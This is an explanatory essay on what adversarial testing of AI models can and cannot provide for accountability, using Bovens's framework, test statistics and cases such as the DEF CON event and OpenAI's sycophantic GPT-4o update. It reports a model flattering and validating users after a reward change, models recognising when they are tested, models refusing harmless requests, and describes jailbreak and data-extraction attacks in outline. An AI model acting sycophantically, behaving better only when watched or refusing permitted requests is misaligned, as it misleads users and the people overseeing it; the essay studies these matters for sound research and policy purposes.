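# What forms of accountability adversarial testing of AI can and cannot provide

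## What are adversarial testing and accountability?

Adversarial testing, or red teaming, is trying to make an AI system behave in harmful or unintended ways to find its flaws. A tester might try to talk a chatbot into explaining how to make a weapon or revealing someone's private data. Developers, the companies that build advanced AI models and decide how to release them, test their own models and hire outsiders to test them too. Academics, hobbyists and governments also test models. A finding is a documented result that shows a flaw or a risk.

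Accountability is a much older idea, from law and public administration. Roughly, an organisation is accountable when it has to explain its conduct to somebody who can question and judge it, and when it may face consequences as a result.

People often link adversarial testing with accountability, but testing does not guarantee it. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on how people report AI flaws, describes independent evaluation as a cornerstone of AI accountability. *AI Red-Teaming Is Not a One-Stop Solution to AI Harms* (Friedler, Singh and colleagues, 2023) notes that red teaming had become a popular proposal among people who otherwise wanted different policies, from privacy law to bans on some uses of AI. Yet a red team can find a serious flaw, document it well, and report it to a company that owes nobody an explanation. Whether testing holds anyone to account depends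 on who receives the finding, what they may ask, what consequences can follow, and whether people already harmed receive any remedy.

### From war games to chatbots

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red teaming" to *Kriegsspiel*, a tabletop game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which blue pieces stood for Prussian troops and red ones for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, kept the colours in its Cold War simulations, with red for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began sending red teams against classified computer systems to find weaknesses before a real attacker did. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Pentagon and the CIA set up units to argue against the prevailing views within their own organisations.

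All of these teams worked for the organisation they were attacking. Computer security also has a tradition of testing by outsiders, which Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues trace in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*. Hackers in the 1980s broke into systems uninvited, and governments treated them as criminals. By the late 1990s, some of them were publishing the flaws they found on mailing lists to press companies into fixing them. In 1998 the US Senate invited members of one hacker group, L0pht, to testify. By the early 2010s, firms such as Google and Facebook were paying outsiders to report bugs. AI testing draws on both traditions, which have very different relations to accountability: the adviser reports privately to the organisation's leaders, while the outsider uses publicity to put pressure on it.

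Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. The practice spread quickly in 2022, when Google DeepMind used a language model to generate test cases, OpenAI had experts probe its image generator DALL·E 2, and Anthropic paid crowdworkers to write prompts that would draw out harmful answers. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025) dates OpenAI's use of outside testers to the DALL·E 2 launch.

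Most AI red teaming now consists of prompting, which means typing inputs to a model, watching how it responds and adapting. This works because a language model receives its instructions and the user's text through the same channel, so users can disguise their text as instructions. Anyone who can use the system can therefore also attack it. Security specialists complain that prompting is only a small part of what red teams used to do, which included examining staff, procedures and whether the whole plan was wise. One practitioner told Singh and colleagues that the job had been to tell an organisation it needed a risk assessment, and never to attack models. Majumdar and colleagues likewise want red teams to start before a system is built, by asking whether the problem needs AI at all.

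The term briefly had an official definition in the United States. President Joe Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities" in AI, often under controlled conditions and with the developer's help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that this was broader than the usual meaning in security, since the testing did not have to use adversarial methods. The order was rescinded on January 20, 2025, according to *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* from NIST, the US standards agency.

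### How a test runs

Singh and colleagues find that most red teaming of generative AI follows four steps. The organisers assemble a group of testers, give them access to the system, ask them to draw out undesirable behaviour, and then analyse the evidence to mitigate that behaviour and test future models.

A public event at DEF CON, the annual hacker conference, followed these steps in August 2023. According to Friedler and colleagues, more than 2,200 people took part in 50-minute slots, with access to eight language models from companies including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. They chose from 21 fixed challenges. One was to get a model to reveal a hidden credit card number, which testers did more than a thousand times. Judges accepted about half of all submissions as real demonstrations of a flaw. Some participants complained that fixed challenges left no room for surprises and that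 the event was therefore not red teaming.

Unlike the other steps, the fourth is usually one the testers cannot carry out, because only somebody with control of the model can change it. Majumdar and colleagues say the work involves tracking each finding, ranking it by risk, putting a mitigation in place, and checking that the fix has not broken something else. Without this follow-up, in their view, the exercise is a performance. They also hold that an organisation need not address every risk its red team identifies, and they praise red teaming for a "blameless" openness about mistakes. That is sensible advice for a team that wants colleagues to speak freely, but it falls short of accountability, which requires that somebody be able to blame.

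### Who does the testing

Auditors classify their work by who performs it, and AI testers have adopted the same categories. In first-party testing, the developer's own staff do the testing. In second-party testing, people under contract to the developer do it, and in third-party testing, people independent of the developer do it.

The term "second-party" comes from auditing, where its meaning was slightly different. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) describes the older convention, in which the other side of a contract performs or commissions a second-party audit, as when a city buys a face-recognition system and checks it for bias. That auditor works for the buyer, whereas a contracted red-teamer works for the seller. The older convention is also stricter about third parties, who are supposed to have an engagement to audit and, typically, a standard to audit against. Journalists, academics and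 non-profits have exposed many failures in AI systems without either.

A company's statements about its own AI benefit from inside access, but readers have reason to doubt them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds the reverse problem with outsiders, who may have no conflict of interest but too little access to assess the risk. Many can only send prompts and read the replies, and cannot see the model's internal workings. A reader can learn from the label who did the test and for whom, but not whether the developer has to respond. A developer can leave a third-party report unanswered as easily as an internal memo.

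### Bovens's definition of accountability

Much of the writing on AI accountability starts from a definition by Mark Bovens, a professor of public administration at Utrecht. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens was writing about the European Union, and he thought "accountability" had become a catch-all term for good intentions. The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the landholders of England to count what they possessed and report it to him. People now expect rulers to account to the ruled instead.

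Bovens proposed a narrow meaning that an observer could check. Accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum, the forum being whoever receives the account. He breaks it into seven elements:

1. There is a relationship between an actor and a forum.
2. The actor has an obligation to give an account, and is not simply choosing to.
3. The account explains and justifies; publicity material does not count.
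4. Its subject is the actor's own conduct.
5. The forum can pose questions.
6. The forum can pass judgement.
7. The actor may face consequences.

The credit card challenge shows that a test alone does not provide accountability. Suppose a tester gets a shop's chatbot to reveal a real customer's card number and tells the developer. There is now a finding, but none of the listed elements is in place. If a data-protection regulator then has the power to demand an explanation, there is a forum and an obligation: the developer must explain why the model had access to the number, what the developer's own tests had shown, and why it released the product anyway. The last question is about the developer's conduct rather than the model's behavior.

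The relationship has three stages. The actor informs the forum about what it did, the two debate it, and the forum judges. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) adapts these stages to AI as a sequence of states: a request to explain, the response, the debate, judgement and sanction. It notes that other accounts often leave out the debate. Debate is also easy to skip in practice, since a developer can publish a long safety report and take no questions, in which case it has only informed people.

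On the seventh element, Bovens agrees with those who think possible sanctions are essential, but he prefers the looser word "consequences" because he has in mind bodies such as ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot punish anyone but still get results for complainants. Consequences can be formal, like fines, or informal, like a ruined reputation. The forum does not have to impose them itself. For example, an audit office exposes waste, parliament then presses the minister, and the minister presses the agency. A red team could in principle take the audit office's place in such a chain, provided the rest of the chain exists.

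### Forums and obligations

Public bodies answer to several audiences at once. Bovens names five kinds of forum, though he says the list is not complete. He also classifies accountability by why the actor gives an account. The obligation is vertical when the forum has formal power over the actor, and horizontal when the actor answers to equals or the public at large by choice or out of a moral sense. Diagonal obligations fall between the two. For example, an inspector may have little power to compel the actor, but reports to a minister or parliament that has plenty.

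| Kind of forum | Examples for public bodies | Usual obligation | Possible counterpart for an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Voters, parliaments, parties, the media | Vertical | A legislative committee that questions a chief executive |
| Legal | Civil, administrative and criminal courts | Vertical | A court hearing a claim over harm from a chatbot |
| Administrative | Auditors, inspectors, ombudsmen | Diagonal | A regulator or a government testing institute |
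| Professional | Professional associations, disciplinary tribunals | Vertical | A disciplinary body for AI engineers, where one exists |
| Social | Interest groups, charities, clients | Horizontal | Users, researchers and campaign groups |

The right-hand column is only approximate. A regulator that can order a model off the market has vertical power, but a testing institute that needs the developer's consent may have none. Bovens doubted whether social forums provide full accountability, because they often cannot judge or sanction, and many are not clearly defined groups that an actor could report to and argue with.

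Having several forums creates what he calls the problem of many eyes. Each wants different information and applies different criteria, so the same conduct can satisfy one and fail another. A version of this already exists in AI flaw reporting, where Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found that they disagree about what counts as reportable. For example, if someone reported a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model past its safeguards, CERT, a coordination centre for software security, would want to know whether it is a vulnerability. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, takes reports of security incidents, and the OECD sorts cases by its own list of harms. The forms range from 7 fields to 53. Most of these bodies are weak forums at best, because they collect reports but cannot make a developer answer. However, a developer facing real regulators with criteria this far apart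 would have the same problem.

The problem of many hands is the reverse, and probably the harder one for AI. The forum is clear enough, but so many people contribute to a policy that an outsider cannot tell who did what. Suppose a programming assistant leaks a customer's password. One company trained the model, another built it into a code editor and wrote its standing instructions, and the customer's own staff connected it to the files. Each can blame the others. Longpre and colleagues give a real example of how the source of a problem becomes hard to trace. Anthropic's Claude has several families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface and other firms' products, such as the code editor Cursor. Most reporting forms record only the model's name. *Follow the Norm* (2026) still lists many hands among the main barriers to accountability for AI.

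Bovens describes four ways for a forum to decide whom to hold to account. It can treat the whole organisation as one actor, call the person at the top, pick any member to answer for all, or work out each individual's share. The last is the fairest and takes the most effort. Courts and regulators often prefer to hold the organisation to account, which spares them from working out who did what inside it. When several firms contributed to the product, they still have to decide which one is accountable.

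### What accountability is not

Bovens distinguishes accountability from transparency, participation and control, which are easily confused with it. Transparency gives a forum information it can use, but nobody in particular has to scrutinise what is published. A developer can post its red-team results online and never be questioned about them. Participation involves people before a decision is made. A company that invites members of the public to say which chatbot answers they find offensive may build a better product, but it has not justified anything to them and they cannot judge it. Control is broader than accountability because it includes directing people's conduct without asking them to explain it, as when a government orders developers to install a particular filter.

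Accountability concerns past conduct, while much red teaming takes place before a release. Accountability can still affect those earlier decisions because, as Bovens notes, actors who expect an unpleasant hearing adjust their plans in advance. A developer that knows it will have to explain next year why it ignored a finding has a reason to fix the problem now.

### Remedy, sanction and redress

What follows a finding can take several forms, and one may come without the others. Return to the chatbot that gives out card numbers. If the developer changes the system so that it no longer can, that is a remedy. If a regulator fines the developer for having released it in that state, that is a sanction. If the customers get back the money that thieves took from their accounts, that is redress. (Lawyers often use "remedy" for what a court awards a claimant. Here it always means correcting the flaw.)

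Red teams mostly aim at remedy, or fixing the flaw. A company can do this quickly and completely without compensating customers for their losses, and some companies pay compensation but leave the flaw in place. Friedler and colleagues distinguish remedy from redress. They advise anyone who runs a red-teaming exercise to commit in advance to a plan for mitigating what it finds. If the system is already in use, they say there should also be pathways to redress for those it has harmed.

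### When the actor is a private company

Bovens developed his model for organisations and officials that exercise public authority, and part of it depends on that setting. In a democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate it to ministers, who delegate it to civil servants. Delegating power gives each group the right to question the next, so civil servants are accountable to ministers, ministers to representatives, and representatives to voters. His standards for assessing accountability (democratic control, checks on power, and learning) also presuppose a government.

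An AI developer is outside this chain. No voter or minister appointed its executives, and a legislature that dislikes their answers cannot dismiss them as it might a minister. Their power was delegated by owners and directors, whose interests are partly commercial. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes the resulting conflict, in which the same company pursues capability, speed and market share while deciding whether its own system is too risky to release. An internal forum may well ask hard questions, but it has no automatic reason to ask them on the public's behalf.

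So the obligation has to come instead from a statute, a contract, or the developer's own promise. A promise is the weakest of these, because the company that made it can usually withdraw it. The Congressional Research Service, in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, sees a related weakness in a later US order, Executive Order 14409. Companies that join its voluntary framework may face more probing questions about their red-teaming results, but major developers may decline to join and would then not face those questions.

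The model is still useful for companies. Bovens points out that many forums never delegated anything to the actors before them. A court, for example, does not appoint the officials it tries. Its authority comes from law, which also binds firms. Companies are in one respect easier to hold to account than public bodies. Most Western countries accept that a corporation can be liable in civil, administrative and even criminal law, while most European states exempt at least some of their own public bodies from criminal liability.

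Scholars of algorithms have also looked for a substitute for the missing voters, and they tend to choose the people the systems affect. *A relationship and not a thing* (2022) adds the public to Bovens's pair of actor and forum, with courts often arbitrating disputes over harm. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) goes further and argues that people harmed by blameworthy action almost always belong to the forum and are entitled to demand an explanation. This is persuasive as a moral claim, since a customer whose card number leaked has a stronger claim to an answer than any shareholder. But it supplies only some of the seven elements. The customer may deserve an answer and still be unable to make the company give one, unless a law, a regulator or a court provides the means.

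## What can a test finding show about a developer's conduct?

Even a court or regulator with full power to question a developer needs evidence of what the developer did. Red teaming mostly produces evidence about the model. A typical finding is a transcript of a harmful reply, which may contain nothing about the people who built and released the model.

### From the model's failure to the developer's fault

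The company behind the shop chatbot that leaked a card number might have tested it for months without seeing the problem, then fixed it within two days of hearing from an outside tester. Or the company's own red team might have reported the flaw six weeks before launch, and managers might have refused the engineers' proposal to cut off the chatbot's access to the payment database because the change would have delayed the launch. The transcript could be identical in both cases, but most people would judge the company much more harshly in the second.

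Before a forum can move from "the model revealed a card number" to "the developer acted wrongly", it has to establish what the developer knew, or would have known if it had looked. It needs dates, because ignoring a report before launch is different from receiving one afterwards. It has to work out what else the developer could have done and how burdensome that would have been. It also needs a standard for how a developer in that position should act, which might come from a statute, a contract or the developer's own published policy.

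Test findings are most useful for showing what a developer knew and when. A dated internal report shows that somebody at the company knew about the flaw by that date, which is one reason test records can matter as evidence in court. A finding by an outsider after release shows only that the flaw existed and that someone with that tester's skill and access could discover it. Nobody at the company may have known about it.

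### Product and procedure

How much evidence a forum needs beyond the transcript depends on what the developer is accountable for. Bovens, drawing on Day and Klein's work on public services, distinguishes accountability for a product from accountability for a procedure. If a law forbids any chatbot from revealing payment data, however careful its developer was, the rule is about the product, and the transcript provides most of the evidence needed to prove a breach. If the law instead requires developers to test for data leaks before release and record why they went ahead, the forum needs the test plan, the results and the record of the decision, and the transcript is only a reason to ask for them.

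A developer can release a flawed product despite being careful, or a sound one by luck despite being careless. When nobody could have found every flaw, it is usually fairer to judge the developer's procedure than the product. But Bovens warns that too much emphasis on controlling officials' integrity can lead to a "proceduralism" that makes organisations less effective. An AI developer could likewise complete every required test and learn very little from them.

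### Proving that a flaw exists

A single transcript can prove that a flaw exists. If the chatbot revealed a real card number once, any number of clean conversations afterwards would not disprove the flaw. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red teaming an "existence proof".

Red teaming cannot prove that a model has no flaws. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that people often hear "we will red-team this model for safety" as a promise that the model will be safe afterwards, when the exercise only shows some of what can happen under particular conditions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as effective at identifying vulnerabilities but notes that red teams sometimes miss them.

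Nobody can test every input. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) compares this with ordinary software testing, where a program can have far too many possible paths to check. Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a safe answer now and a harmful one later. In an experiment reported in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), researchers ran each prompt five times on a Qwen model, and 4,923 prompts produced no failure. When they ran each prompt 150 times, 790 of those 4,923, or 16%, failed at least once. The share of all answers that were unsafe barely changed, from 7.50% to 7.54%. The model had not become worse, but the extra runs gave its rarer failures more chances to appear. For a Gemma model, the equivalent figure was 3.8% of prompts.

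A red-team finding also does not show how often a flaw affects ordinary users. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) proposes using red teams to identify failures, then field tests to measure how often those failures occur in regular use. In a field test, researchers watch people use a system over days or weeks.

### Zero failures in 3,000 conversations

A clean result does carry some information, and for ordinary use it is possible to calculate how much. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 conversations at random from the kind its users have. Each is independent of the others, and none contains a failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of getting n clean conversations in a row is (1 − p)^n. The highest failure rate that the test leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

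(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when p is small.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths in their series of operations.

If a test of 3,000 conversations finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were any higher, a test this size would find no failures less than 5% of the time. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but the result is compatible with a rate of 0.1%, which would mean 1,000 failures a day if the model had a million such conversations daily. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need to test three million conversations and find no failures. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes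 that a model often receives orders of magnitude more queries after release than in testing.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight public test suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. A model that fails on average once in a thousand prompts would pass all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a widely cited suite, 59% of the time. Kaur, who works at a security company's research lab, does not conclude that such tests are worthless. If a model passes 299 prompts without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a hundred prompts.

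This arithmetic helps in judging a developer's conduct when the developer describes its results. A company that ran 520 prompts and announced that its chatbot never leaks card numbers claimed more than it knew, and a forum can ask it to justify the claim. To do so, the forum needs the numbers of failures and trials. Kaur looked for both in nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result that reported both exactly.

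### Prompts chosen by attackers

The bound holds for conversations drawn at random from ordinary use, but attackers choose what they type. Suppose the shop's chatbot reveals card numbers only when somebody writes the request as a refund form in Welsh. Ordinary customers almost never do this, so 3,000 random conversations would very probably miss it. An attacker who discovers the trick can use it repeatedly, and the chatbot will fail nearly every time. The 0.1% bound would still be correct for ordinary customers, but it would not apply to the attacker's conversations. Kaur makes the general point that a clean result on one set of inputs puts no upper limit on failures in a differently drawn set, unless there is some further reason to think the two are alike.

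Attackers can also keep trying. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of working on each attempt has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts.

A developer's evidence is stronger if its red team also chose prompts as an attacker would, but the 3/n rule does not apply to those prompts either. A skilled tester bases each prompt on the last reply, so the prompts are not independent, and Kaur would count a hundred of them as one trial. The value of a failed attack as evidence depends on how often the team succeeds against models already known to be dangerous or acceptable. Suppose a team gets harmful answers in 90% of its campaigns against a dangerous model and in 10% of those against an acceptable one. If its campaign against a new model gets none, that result is nine times as likely for an acceptable model as for a dangerous one. Kaur finds that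 developers routinely build models suitable for such a check but almost never publish the team's success rate. A forum could reasonably ask for it.

Models may also notice that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had 12 language models classify transcripts as tests or real use. They scored between 0.76 and 0.89, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The paper did not measure whether models act on this ability, but a model that behaves better when it recognises a test could pass and still fail in real use.

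### What early exercises put on record

A test alone can establish little about the developer, so much depends on what the developer discloses alongside it. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises from the first wave of chatbots and their predecessors: those for DeepMind's Gopher, Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4 and two versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the public event at DEF CON.

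All six exercises found problematic behaviour, and none led to a decision not to release the model. In three of the six, the organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour, and in one of those three they released all 38,961 attacks. Nobody published the complete cost. The developers often left out details of their fixes, so Feffer and colleagues found it hard to tell whether the developers had dealt with the risks.

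Feffer and colleagues found no case in which a developer stopped a release, but they searched public reports and could have missed some, since a company that abandons a model after a bad test has little reason to publish a report. Releasing a model after a test finds a flaw can also be reasonable if the developer fixes the flaw first or if the flaw is minor. The more serious problem for accountability is that outsiders could not tell whether either was true, so they had evidence that the models misbehaved but too little to judge the decision to release them.

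The comparison also shows how the organisation of a test affects what testers find. Crowdworkers and members of the public had roughly 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Risks that take longer to draw out may have gone untested. Two of the developers, by contrast, described red teaming lasting six or seven months before release. A forum judging whether a developer looked hard enough would learn more from how the testing was organised than from the number of flaws found.

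### The system around the model

Majumdar and colleagues argued in 2025 that AI red teaming concentrates on models and neglects the systems and organisations around them. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, from conception to retirement, and want red teams at every one. Before release, a team might ask where the data came from or what a third-party component could do. After release, it might check whether anyone would notice the system getting worse. Red teams would also examine a company's structure and incentives, and ask about its conduct: "What did we do, or not do, that could lead to failure?"

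Testing the chatbot alone can show that it gives out card numbers, but not that nobody was responsible for deciding which databases it could read, or that the launch team's bonuses depended on the launch date. Outsiders can learn such things only if the developer lets them examine its internal practices, as some developers now do for invited evaluators.

CSET makes a similar criticism but acknowledges that testers focus narrowly because their time is limited. CSET also points out that how much a language model helps someone break into a computer network depends partly on the network, which testers don't see if they examine only the model. The case for wider testing is persuasive, but Majumdar and colleagues offer a framework and no trial of it. They admit that it would be hard to coordinate and that methods from computer security may not transfer to AI.

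### Who decides what counts as a flaw

Testers need a definition of failure before they can record one. Schwartz and colleagues say a red-teaming challenge needs a policy or set of rules for identifying violations. A developer that organises the exercise largely chooses those rules. CSET observes that a company's predictions about how its models will affect the world determine who joins the red team and which scenarios it tries, and influence what the company does with the results. The findings may therefore omit harms the company did not foresee.

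When people disagree about whether an output is harmful, the developer can answer a test finding by saying that the output was acceptable. Feffer and colleagues call a risk "dissentive" if people dispute its definition or seriousness, as with hate speech, and "consentive" if they agree that a system should never produce it, as with leaked private data. Of the 104 research papers they surveyed, 69 dealt only with dissentive risks, 19 only with consentive ones, 14 with both and two with neither. They think dissentive risks have had too much attention, partly because attempts to prevent them have made some models refuse harmless requests, such as a question about how to buy a can of Coke. But a contested harm can still be serious, and people targeted by hate speech may not accept that dealing with it should wait until everyone agrees on a definition.

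A high failure rate is poor evidence that a developer did anything wrong when answering most of the test prompts wouldn't clearly break its policies. Chouldechova and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, re-examined a set of prompts that other researchers had written to break AI companies' usage policies. Those researchers had reported attack success rates above 80% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the category of political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering only one of the ten prompts in that category would clearly break OpenAI's policy. They judged that seven were borderline and two broke no rule.

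The scoring can mislead even when the definition is sound, because testers often use another AI model to mark the answers. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the marker marks about 80% of each system's answers correctly. Because the marker makes different kinds of mistake on the two systems, one appears to fail 60% of the time and the other 46%. A regulator who compared those figures would wrongly blame one developer more than the other.

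Kaur proposes that developers register the harms they will test for, and the results that would change their decision, before they decide whether to release a model. A forum could then compare what the developer said it would do with what it did. This would provide evidence about procedure that no transcript can supply. But the developer would still set the standard. A company that promises little can keep its promise and still release a dangerous product, so someone outside the company has to be able to say the promise was inadequate.

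## Who inside the company must answer for the findings?

When a developer's own red team finds a flaw, colleagues and managers usually hear about it first. Suppose a tester at the company behind the shop chatbot gets the chatbot to reveal a card number six weeks before launch. She sends the transcript to the head of the red team, who ranks it against the team's other findings and passes it to the product manager. The product manager has a deadline and a limited number of engineers. He can assign an engineer to cut off the chatbot's access to the payment database, or list the flaw as a known issue and carry on. If the fix would delay the launch, the choice goes to an executive, who may see the flaw as one line in a summary of twenty open problems.

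In hierarchical accountability, each person answers to the one above. A middle manager is a forum for those below and an actor to those above, so the product manager questions the engineers and then answers the executive's questions. Everyone knows whom to report to, but news of a flaw has to pass through people it may embarrass. A product manager who reports that the chatbot leaks card numbers is also reporting that his product is not ready. The obligation to explain also runs only upwards, so the manager does not have to tell the tester why the company released the chatbot despite the flaw she found.

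### What a committee or board can do

A product manager can fix a flaw in one product, or delay the product for as long as his superiors allow. He usually can't make another department retrain the underlying model, and he can't overrule a chief executive who wants to launch. A board of directors can do both. It can also dismiss the chief executive, change how the company rewards its managers, and call in the tester to hear about the flaw directly.

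A safety committee has only as much of this power as the company gives it. OpenAI announced a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, weeks after dismantling an earlier safety team. Morris (2024) reported in *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees* that the committee would initially make recommendations on critical safety and security decisions, and that Sam Altman, the chief executive, would lead it. Recommendations can influence decisions, as those of ombudsmen show. But a chief executive who leads the committee is helping to judge decisions for which he is responsible.

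To work as an accountability forum, a committee needs to see findings that managers would rather not forward and to question whoever decided to go ahead with the release. It also needs to be able to act on a bad answer, for example by delaying the release or by taking the matter to a board that can. Without these powers, the committee is closer to an adviser, and the executive can launch despite its objections.

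### How findings lose force on the way up

For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. They recruited through sites such as LinkedIn and WeChat, then asked participants to suggest others. The group included companies' own red teamers, engineers who tested as a second job, contractors and five university researchers. More than half had less than a year of experience. Two early interviews helped refine the questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes.

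Eleven participants described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described red teaming just before the public release. By then fixes are expensive, especially fixes to the basic design. One tester's team, working on weather-prediction software, generated false disaster warnings, which the company's leaders at first thought might make good social media promotion. The team also got into the system through a back door and paused the sensors that fed it. The tester said the leaders then became furious and ordered the attacks to stop. The engineers defending the system had no way to repair the weakness.

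On the fifth day of an exercise, another tester's boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the system's defenders) win to avoid a lot of trouble later. The red team was also often smaller and more junior than the other side. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

Some companies tested only for what a regulator might punish. An expert on a government project received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Such a test will miss any harm that nobody put on the list. An engineer at an e-commerce company said that her company would not be the worst in the industry on AI safety but aimed to be second worst, because regulators were unlikely to single it out.

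Familiarity can also weaken a test before there is any finding to suppress. One participant said internal red teamers knew how their colleagues had trained the model, so they tended to look for bugs where that knowledge led them to expect some.

Seventeen interviews can't establish how common any of this is, and China's rules on sensitive content may produce a kind of box-ticking that is less common elsewhere. Ren and colleagues mostly heard the testers' side, so a manager may have had good reasons to stop an attack on weather sensors. Some accounts were more encouraging. One team testing an AI therapy system arranged for a human counsellor to help when a test user showed signs of distress. Still, the interviews suggest that hints and deadlines can weaken a finding without anyone formally deciding to ignore it, a problem that an organisation chart would not show.

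### Whose judgement counts

Testers cannot report a harm to their superiors if they don't recognise it. In *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge*, an essay that draws on their earlier research, Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues (2024) of Microsoft Research ask whose values a red team applies. They compare red-teaming with the early days of social media, when platforms relied on their own employees to decide which posts were harmful. The rule of thumb was "Feel bad? Take it down". Employees who did not resemble the platforms' users often underestimated the harms that women and racial minorities faced.

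The same could happen in AI companies. Gillespie and colleagues note that OpenAI consulted more than 50 outside experts before releasing GPT-4 in 2023, but that most came from cybersecurity or from "trust and safety", the industry's name for policing harmful content. Employees on red teams may have little training in history, law or ethics, and companies do not reward them for getting it.

The essay is equally concerned with the testers' position as workers. Salaried red teamers usually have secure jobs, but they may be unable to refuse an assignment, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from raising concerns in public. Companies are also shifting the work to outside vendors, often overseas, which makes it harder to identify and protect the people who do it. Ren and colleagues found a red team of four part-time interns. At another company, managers gradually moved the testing of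 AI pornography to women, whom they considered less likely to quit. People in these positions may know a flaw better than anyone else in the company but have little standing to insist that somebody fix it.

Commercial pressure can also work in the red team's favor. Gillespie and colleagues note that business customers want chatbots that behave consistently and do not make things up, so the first company to offer them could capture the market. Similarly, a shop that leaks its customers' card numbers will lose business. Management and the red team therefore often want the same thing, though flaws that users enjoy are harder cases.

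### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI released such a flaw to ChatGPT's users in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. A week after completing the release, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explained what had gone wrong.

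OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers and rewarding those that score well. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI's early assessment was that the new score and other changes had together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the launch, OpenAI's automated tests looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, in what it informally called "vibe checks". Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of it in GPT-4o for a while, but no test in the launch process measured it.

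OpenAI then had to decide whether to launch. The automated tests and the user trial had produced good results, but a few human testers were uneasy. OpenAI launched, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to put those results above the testers' concerns.

These testers were doing spot checks, which OpenAI listed separately from red teaming. It said red teaming had always carried weight in its launch decisions. The case is therefore better evidence of how a developer treats its testers' judgement than of how it handles a documented attack. OpenAI's decision to release the update was also more defensible than it looks in hindsight, because a company that withheld every update that felt slightly off to somebody would release very few. But it could have asked the testers what was bothering them and delayed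 the update while it looked into their answers.

In its account, OpenAI wrote "we decided to launch" without giving the name or job title of anyone who made the decision, and did not mention whether the testers' doubts had reached a safety committee or the board. In Bovens's terms, the organisation is answering as a single actor. That may be enough for an outsider who wants to blame OpenAI, but it does not show whether anyone inside had to justify the decision to a superior.

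OpenAI corrected the problem quickly. It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It also promised to treat problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the metrics looked good. It said it would give more weight to hands-on testing and announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

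OpenAI candidly explained its conduct and admitted a mistake, which is more than many companies do. But it chose which questions to answer. Nobody outside the company could ask how many testers had objected, and OpenAI did not name anyone who would check whether it kept its promises.

### The *Challenger* comparison

In a much more serious case, engineers at the company that made the space shuttle *Challenger*'s booster rockets advised against launching in cold weather, and managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart in January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The official inquiry concentrated on technical and managerial causes. In *Accountability in the Public Sector*, Romzek and Dubnick (1987) thought this too narrow and looked at the demands on NASA, the US space agency, as an institution.

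Romzek and Dubnick distinguish four kinds of accountability. Legal accountability means that an outside body enforces rules. Political accountability means responding to politicians and other constituencies, while bureaucratic accountability means following superiors and procedures. Professional accountability relies on experts to apply the standards of their field. Public agencies commonly face all four, and Romzek and Dubnick argue that NASA's efforts to satisfy political and bureaucratic demands distracted it from the professional standards that had been its strength.

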